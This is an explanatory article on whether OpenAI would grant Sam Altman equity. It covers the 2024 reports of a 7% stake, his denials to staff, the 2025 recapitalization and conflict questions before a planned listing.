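In September 2024, four months after Altman explained on All-In why he had no equity, reports appeared that OpenAI might give him some. He told staff that no such plan existed, according to people who heard him. The board's chair said the same day that directors had discussed the idea. OpenAI then spent another year reorganizing its ownership, and Altman received no shares.

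### The reports of September 25, 2024

Reuters reported the plan first. In *OpenAI to remove non-profit control and give Sam Altman equity, sources say*, Hu and Cai described a plan to turn the business into a public benefit corporation that the nonprofit's board would no longer control. OpenAI would also try to remove the cap on investors' returns, and Altman would receive equity for the first time. Their unnamed sources did not make clear how much equity he would receive.

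Later that day, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI was discussing a 7% stake for Altman, in a story The Irish Times (2024) carried in full. Bloomberg added that the stake was still under negotiation and might change or never materialize.

OpenAI was then trying to raise $6.5 billion at a $150 billion valuation, at which a 7% stake would have been worth $10.5 billion. That was nearly ten times Forbes's estimate of Altman's net worth in late 2024.

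The $10.5 billion figure applies only if OpenAI gave Altman full shares. Stock options, or a profits interest like the staff's, would normally pay only for later growth. If the company's value had doubled to $300 billion, with no new shares issued, 7% in full shares would have been worth $21 billion and 7% in options about half that. Neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reported which form the grant would take.

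The plan would also have removed Altman's main stated reason for having no equity, which was that the nonprofit's board needed a disinterested majority. If that board no longer controlled the business, its members would not decide how much to pay investors, so it would matter much less whether one of them owned shares.

### What Altman told staff

Altman spoke to employees by video on Thursday, September 26. Three senior people, including the chief technology officer, Mira Murati, had announced the day before that they were leaving, and he had called the meeting to answer questions about it.

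At a staff meeting, Altman denied that there were plans to give him a "giant equity stake" and called the information "just not true". He also said, "There are no current plans here." CNBC based its report on the account of one attendee, who asked not to be named because the meeting was only for employees. NBC Boston's *Sam Altman tells OpenAI staff there's no plan for him to receive* reproduces CNBC's story.

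The Information reported that Altman called the 7% figure "ludicrous" and said it was too high, according to Quartz. He reportedly also said there were "good reasons" for him not to take equity, but did not elaborate. That remark probably comes from the same article. Matt Levine, who writes Bloomberg's Money Stuff newsletter, quoted a passage containing both comments from a news report that relied on someone who had heard them. The passage says he was speaking to "some employees", so he may have said this at a smaller gathering.

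Each account depends on one unnamed person, so Altman's exact words are less certain than those in the Senate transcript. In both accounts, he rejected a large stake and investors wanted him to have equity. CNBC's source said that the finance chief, Sarah Friar, also told the meeting about the investors' concerns.

Altman also spoke publicly that day at Italian Tech Week in Turin. He said most of what he had seen linking the departures to a restructuring was "just totally wrong", but confirmed that the board had been considering a change of structure for almost a year.

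### What the denials ruled out

Bret Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, told CNBC in a statement that the board had discussed whether paying Altman in equity would benefit the company and its mission, "but no specific figures have been discussed nor have any decisions been made".

| Possibility | Altman's reported remarks | Taylor's statement |
|---|---|---|
| The board had discussed giving him equity | Not addressed | Confirmed |
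| The board had discussed a figure | Called 7% "ludicrous" | Denied |
| OpenAI had a plan to give him equity | Denied for the present | No decision made |
| OpenAI might give him equity later | Not ruled out | Not ruled out |

The words "giant" and "current" limited Altman's denial. If OpenAI had given him a 1% stake the following year, worth $1.5 billion at the same valuation, nothing he reportedly said would have been false. His mention of "good reasons" came closest to rejecting equity altogether, but he could have had good reasons against taking it and still accepted it later.

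Quiroz-Gutierrez (2024), in *Sam Altman denies reports he will get a gargantuan equity stake*, wrote that Altman's statement contradicted the reports. The contradiction is weaker than it seems, because Bloomberg had described a negotiation that might not lead to an agreement, and Altman denied that there was a plan. Bloomberg's 7% conflicts more clearly with Taylor's statement that no figures had come up. Both could be right if Taylor was speaking only for the board. Hu and Cai reported that OpenAI was still working out the plan with lawyers and shareholders, who could have discussed 7% before any figure reached the board, whose nine directors had to approve the plan.

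When Fortune asked OpenAI whether Altman might receive equity, a spokesperson referred the magazine to Taylor's statement. The company's official answer left more room for a grant than Altman's remarks to staff had.

### The investors' case and Altman's resistance

Investors made the usual argument that a chief executive should gain or lose along with them. The reported plan to lift the cap on returns would have strengthened that argument, because without a cap investors had more to lose if the chief executive passed up profits.

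Karthee Madasamy, a venture capitalist at MFV Partners, told Goldman and colleagues that it was unusual for Altman to have no equity, and that a founder in his position would typically still own 7% or more. He thought people might be reacting to the appearance of Altman suddenly cashing in. An ordinary founder receives shares when they are worth almost nothing and becomes rich gradually, whereas Altman would have received billions of dollars in equity at once, for work he had already done without it.

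A source told Goldman and colleagues that investors were "pushing hard" for Altman to have a stake and that he was resisting. According to the source, Altman said investors who did not understand the "intrinsic motivation" of reaching helpful AGI faster should not be investing.

This does not fully answer the investors, who could accept that Altman was highly motivated and still worry about his goals. Someone who wants to reach AGI quickly might spend far more on research than it would ever return in profit, and a large shareholding would give him a reason not to. For the nonprofit, however, that is an argument against the grant, because a leader with no shares is freer to treat investors' money as the near-donation that OpenAI's operating agreement described.

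When the 7% story broke, Levine had guessed that the investors wanted the grant more than Altman did. After the staff meeting, he joked about reaching a point in your career where you offer to work for free and your bosses insist on paying you at least $10 billion. He called Altman's approach "business negging", after the dating tactic of seeming unimpressed with someone to increase their interest. He saw the same tactic in Altman's warnings about AI, which he said had helped OpenAI reach its $150 billion valuation.

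As the joke implies, refusing equity could plausibly strengthen the case for granting it. A chief executive who asks for $10 billion makes the board decide whether he is greedy, but if he says he doesn't want it, investors have to make the argument for him, and he can accept as a favor to them. A former OpenAI employee told Goldman and colleagues something similar, guessing that Altman might be waiting for the new structure to settle before investors brought him an offer.

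Neither Levine nor the former employee had direct evidence of what Altman intended. His refusal is consistent with their interpretation, but equally consistent with his not wanting the shares. The two explanations can be told apart only once he receives an offer or the restructuring is over.

### Who received what in October 2025

OpenAI completed the recapitalization on October 28, 2025. It had dropped the most contentious part of the plan Reuters described, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control. Taylor (2025) wrote in *Built to benefit everyone* that OpenAI had made several changes after nearly a year of talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

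OpenAI has stated how its shares were divided at closing. It valued the Foundation's 26% at about $130 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company. The other dollar amounts below are based on that total.

| Holder | Share | Approximate value |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | $130 billion |
| Microsoft | roughly 27% | $135 billion |
| Current and former employees, and other investors | 47% | $235 billion |

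The Foundation also received a warrant, a right to obtain more shares later at a set price. It can obtain them if OpenAI's share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, and the number of shares depends on how far the price exceeds that level.

Altman is an employee, so the table alone cannot show whether he received part of the 47%. OpenAI told Reuters that day that he was not getting a stake in the restructured company (Sophia, 2025, *OpenAI says CEO Altman will not get a stake*). He kept his small indirect interest through Y Combinator.

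The need for disinterested directors no longer explains why Altman received no equity. OpenAI lists Altman and seven independent directors on the Foundation's board. If none of those seven held a stake, he could have taken shares and the board would still have had seven disinterested members, though he might have had to sit out some votes.

A grant would have cost the charity money, though, unless it made the company more valuable, as the investors argued it would. If OpenAI had issued enough new shares to give Altman 7%, every other holder's portion would have shrunk by 7%, and the Foundation's would have fallen from 26% to about 24.2%. At a valuation of $500 billion, that difference is worth roughly $9 billion.

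OpenAI gave other people large amounts of equity. Fore (2026), in *OpenAI is paying workers $1.5 million in stock-based compensation on average*, called that average the highest of any technology startup in history. Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, testified in May 2026 that his stake was worth about $7 billion, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026). At a valuation of $852 billion, that is about 0.8% of the company, while Greg Brockman's stake of nearly $30 billion is about 3.5%. New share issues would have diluted a 7% stake from 2024, but even half of that stake would have given Altman as much as Brockman.

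### The planned stock-market listing

The prospect of a listing revived the question in 2026, with more attention to Altman's other investments. In April, Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026) summarized a Wall Street Journal report on those investments and noted that he still held no direct equity in OpenAI. Some shareholders doubted that he should lead the company into a listing, according to The Decoder's *Some OpenAI shareholders reportedly question whether Altman can steer the company*, which drew on the Journal's reporting. Their concerns included the proposed investment in Helion and his reported push to get funding for Stoke Space, a rocket maker in which he has a stake. Taylor, who had been mentioned as a possible replacement, called Altman "uniquely qualified" to lead OpenAI.

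Giving Altman shares would reduce this kind of conflict but might not remove it. Suppose he owned 20% of a supplier (an invented figure) and OpenAI overpaid that supplier by $100 million. With no OpenAI shares, he would come out $20 million ahead. With 7% of OpenAI, he would lose about $7 million through those shares and still come out about $13 million ahead. The incentive to overpay would disappear only if he owned at least as large a percentage of OpenAI as of the supplier, so shareholders worried about his side investments would need recusal rules whether or not he had a stake in OpenAI.

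AP (2026) reported that OpenAI filed preliminary paperwork for a listing in June 2026. According to Stan (2026), Altman told Fortune in September that the company would not list that year because of its work on safety and alignment, and called it an "ill-advised moment" to go public.

Altman confirmed in the Vanity Fair interview published in October that he held no direct equity, Dina reported, and OpenAI does not appear to have announced a grant since. So far this counts against the idea that he was refusing equity in order to be offered it. The restructuring ended a year ago, and he came out of it without shares, which he says he regrets. The board could still make a grant before or after a listing. Investors would probably learn of a grant made before a listing from the prospectus, because US companies going public must disclose the shares that their directors and top executives own.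 His interest through Y Combinator might not appear there, since the disclosure rules depend mainly on who can vote or sell the shares, and someone with a passive interest in a fund usually can do neither.
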